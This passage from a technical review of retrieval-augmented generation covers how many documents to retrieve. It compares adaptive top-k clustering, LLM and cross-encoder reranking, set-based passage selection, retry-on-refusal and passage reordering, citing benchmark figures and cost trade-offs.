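The version with a language model worked better because it searched deeper before cutting passages. It chose from the same five passages that the fixed system used, so it can't have found more evidence, and most of the gain presumably came from removing distractors. But the 12-billion-parameter model that chose them had to read all five passages first, so the whole system read more text. When that model also decided how many passages to keep, the score on MuSiQue fell to 17.1%.

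*Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (Xia, Yamangil and Wang, 2026) measures how many results the retriever has to return for each kind of question, which avoids equating facts with passages. The system searches the case files of personal injury lawyers, and its users repeatedly ask for similar things, such as the plaintiff's date of birth or a list of all treatments.

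They grouped 6,820 past questions into 80 clusters by meaning and sampled 21 from each. For each sampled question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every page of the relevant case file, about 190 pages, as irrelevant, partly relevant or fully relevant. They then calculated the question's NDCG, a score that rewards relevant pages near the top of the list, at every k up to 100. The question's k is the last point at which another page raised NDCG by at least 0.001. The cluster's k is the average of these values plus two standard deviations. For example, if the values in a cluster average 20 with a standard deviation of 8, every new question in that cluster gets 36 pages. The cap is 100 pages, and questions with words such as "all" or "every" always get 100.

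In a test on live traffic, the clustered system raised F1 by 36.6% compared with the old setting of k = 50, but it used 51.2% more tokens. It saved tokens only on the simpler questions. The live test had no group with a larger fixed k, so part of the improvement may have come from retrieving more items. In an offline comparison with a fixed k of 100, the clustered system had a higher F1 on the simpler questions and used 41% fewer tokens. On the harder questions, its k was often at the cap of 100.

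Clustering adds almost no delay, because the system already has to turn the question into a vector. Most of the work is in labelling, which at these settings means labelling 190 pages for each of about 1,700 questions, and the developer has to repeat some of it when users start asking new kinds of question. That work makes sense for a busy service in a narrow field, but less so for an assistant that gets questions on everything, because past clusters are a poor guide there.

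### Filtering a long list

A system can retrieve many candidates, rerank them and pass only the top-ranked ones to the language model. This lets the search step find more relevant items while keeping the model's input short, which often improves its answers.

Language models can rerank documents, and some recent systems have them judge each document several times or from several perspectives. Lee, Eo and colleagues tested whether the extra judgments help. They gave every method the same candidates, at most 20 per question, and the same reader. In the simplest method, a model rates each document's relevance from 0 to 5, and the highest-rated ones go into the prompt. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy in percent with three documents in the prompt. CONFLICTS consists of web search results that may disagree, and RAMDocs includes documents about different people or things that share a name.

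| Method | Model calls with 10 candidates | CONFLICTS | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 1 | 56.1 | 16.4 |
| One relevance rating per document | 11 | 63.7 | 19.2 |
| Average of three relevance ratings | 31 | 62.4 | 18.4 |
| Average of three quality ratings | 31 | 64.1 | 18.4 |
| Relevance, consistency and conflict ratings | 22 | 65.8 | 18.6 |
| No filtering, vote among three answers | 3 | 56.1 | 16.4 |

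Rating each document once gave nearly all the benefit. The most elaborate method scored two points higher on CONFLICTS, a difference of only five of 237 questions, and slightly lower on RAMDocs. With five documents in the prompt, a single rating did better than no filtering on all three main question sets, averaged over five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Filtering matters most when the prompt has room for only a few documents. On CONFLICTS, filtering raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 11.4 points and Mistral 7B's by 7.6 with three documents in the prompt. The gains were only 2.1 and 1.3 points with ten documents, when nearly every candidate went into the prompt.

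A larger k can sometimes improve answers as much as filtering does, without the extra step. Mistral 7B scored 65.8% on CONFLICTS with five unfiltered documents, matching the best filtered result with three. Filtering the five documents lowered its score to 63.7%, but raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B, which identifies relevant documents more accurately, from 69.6% to 76.4%.

To rate 50 passages of 200 tokens, a model must read all 10,000 tokens, plus the question and instructions 50 times. If the same model rates and answers, filtering therefore costs more than putting all 50 passages in the prompt. It saves money only if a cheaper model does the rating. For most systems, the sensible first choice looks like a cross-encoder, a small network that reads the question and a passage together and outputs a score without writing any text. With five documents, Lee, Eo and colleagues found that one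 cross-encoder, a BGE reranker, beat Mistral's own ratings by 4.2 points on CONFLICTS and 2.4 on Natural Questions, and matched them on RAMDocs.

### Choosing passages that work together

Rerankers score each passage separately, so the top three passages can be nearly identical. For the question "When was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics born?", the top three might all name Röntgen but omit his birth year.

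*OptiSet*, a method by Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), chooses passages for what they contribute as a set. In the untrained version, a language model breaks the question into smaller ones and picks useful passages for each from 20 candidates. It then checks its picks against the original question alone and drops any that aren't needed. To train a faster version, the researchers ran this process ten times per question and measured how much each resulting set raised the probability that the reader model gave to the correct answer. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the sets that raised it most.

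The table compares the trained version with ordinary retrieval and with the best of five other trained systems on each question set. Those systems always passed three passages to the language model. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. All figures are percentages except those in the last column.

| Questions | Retriever's top three | Best other system's top three | OptiSet | Passages OptiSet kept |
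|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.2 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 2.34 |
| Bamboogle | 17.6 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 2.47 |
| MuSiQue | 8.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 2.47 |
| TriviaQA | 69.0 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 2.70 |

Some form of reranking clearly helped. OptiSet's lead over the best alternative is much less certain because it amounts to one question on Bamboogle, about two on MuSiQue, four on HotpotQA and six on TriviaQA. OptiSet also kept about half a passage less, which saves little when passages have 100 words. The other systems might have done better with five passages, but Jiang, Zhao and colleagues didn't test that. Set selection should help more when items are long or a collection has many duplicates, as with news reports of the same event or the user histories for which ENOUGH builds minimal lists.

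### Retrying after a refusal

A system can also start with a short list and extend it only when the model responds that it can't answer. In *KohakuRAG*, Yeh, Ku and colleagues (2026) used this method in experiments with a system that won a 2025 competition on AI's energy use. Contestants had to answer technical questions from 32 documents, with numbers correct to within 0.1%, and decline when the documents lacked the answer.

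In the system that Yeh, Ku and colleagues tested, a language model writes four search queries for each question, and each query retrieves 16 items by default. The system merges the results and keeps the top 32, which worked better than keeping 16 or keeping everything.

On average, the 32 places held only about 16 separate pieces of text, because several queries often found the same item and a retrieved sentence could sit inside a retrieved paragraph. Removing the repeats would have shortened the retrieved text by 51% without losing any information. Even then, the text would have been 72,000 characters long, far over the 8,000-token limit the paper mentions, so it is unclear how much of it the model read. In any system that runs several queries, it is worth removing duplicates before tuning k.

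When the model declines to answer, the system raises k, the number of items retrieved per query, and searches again. These are the final scores, out of 1, with different limits on the number of retries.

| Retries allowed | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .488 | .836 | .837 |
| 1 | .720 | .843 | .846 |
| 2 | .827 | .854 | .871 |

The large gain at k = 4 may be overstated, because the .488 score without retries looks too low. Other experiments in the paper appear to use the same settings at k = 4 without retries, and their scores range from .678 to .798. Compared with those scores, two retries added between 3 and 15 points. The training set used for these tests was also small, though the paper gives its size as 41 questions in one place and 176 in another.

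Retrying only the questions the model declines makes sense because it uses fewer passages than giving every question the larger number. If the model declines 20% of questions with 10 passages and is then given 30 for each of those, the average is 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 passages per question, about half of 30. Needless refusals were also the system's most common error, at 27% of all errors.

The method depends on the model declining to answer when it should. If it answers wrongly, as the models tested by Joren and colleagues often did with insufficient context, the retry never starts. If the collection doesn't contain the answer, every retry costs money and gives the model another chance to make up an answer. A developer should check how often refusals are justified before adding retries.

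### Making a long list less harmful

If a long list is needed to include the evidence, the remaining option is to make the reader model better at handling it. The strongest models have little to gain, since irrelevant pages lower their VELD-QA scores by only a few points, but smaller models have more room to improve.

Reordering the passages is the easiest remedy. Jin and colleagues proposed putting the highest-ranked passages at both ends of the list, where models tend to use them best. Six passages would go in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2, with the question after the last one. They found that this helped mainly when the list was long.

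Reordering a short list improves answers little or not at all. When Iratni and colleagues placed the relevant passages at the start, middle or end of a list of five, exact match was 54.5%, 53.9% and 55.7%, respectively. In their full system, putting the best passages last added at most 0.3 points. Lee, Eo and colleagues got results at least as good by leaving the selected documents in their original order as by sorting them by rating. Cuconasu and colleagues likewise found that no arrangement of five real search results was significantly better than shuffling them. Reordering takes almost no computation, so it is worth trying with 20 or more items, but hardly worth the trouble with five.

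The position of the question may matter more. Yeh, Ku and colleagues raised their score from .704 to .811 at k = 16 by putting the retrieved text before the question instead of after it. The gain was larger at smaller values of k, but their baselines are less reliable there. Liu and colleagues, however, saw almost no change in question answering when they put the question both before and after the documents. Changing the question's position also requires no extra computation, apart from the few tokens it takes to repeat the question.

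Recitation means having the model copy out the relevant evidence before it answers, which turns a long-context task into a short-context one. In a study of the effect of length alone, Du and colleagues report that recitation improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a set of artificial tests with long prompts. Cao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a similar method, having the model pick out the relevant paragraphs first. If the model mistakes a distractor for evidence, it will presumably copy that out instead.

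Recitation is also slower, because models write one token at a time. Copying two 200-token passages adds 400 tokens of output. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, this costs as much as reading ten more passages of the same length. Recitation is most likely to help when the model has to reason from a few facts buried in a long prompt. It probably helps less with a simple lookup, where copying the evidence is nearly the same task as answering.

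The most demanding remedy is to train the reader on prompts like the ones it will get, including distractors. Jin and colleagues report substantial gains from this. Fusion-in-Decoder and the household-task agent also did much better when their training prompts resembled those they would get in use. The gains for distractors specifically are smaller. In *Lost in the Noise*, training raised a small model's scores on retrieval questions with hard negatives by only a few points.

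Training also ties the system to one model, so a developer who switches to a better one has to repeat the training. Training suits a small reader model that handles many similar questions, such as one on a phone. A developer who can switch to a stronger model will usually gain more from that than from training.
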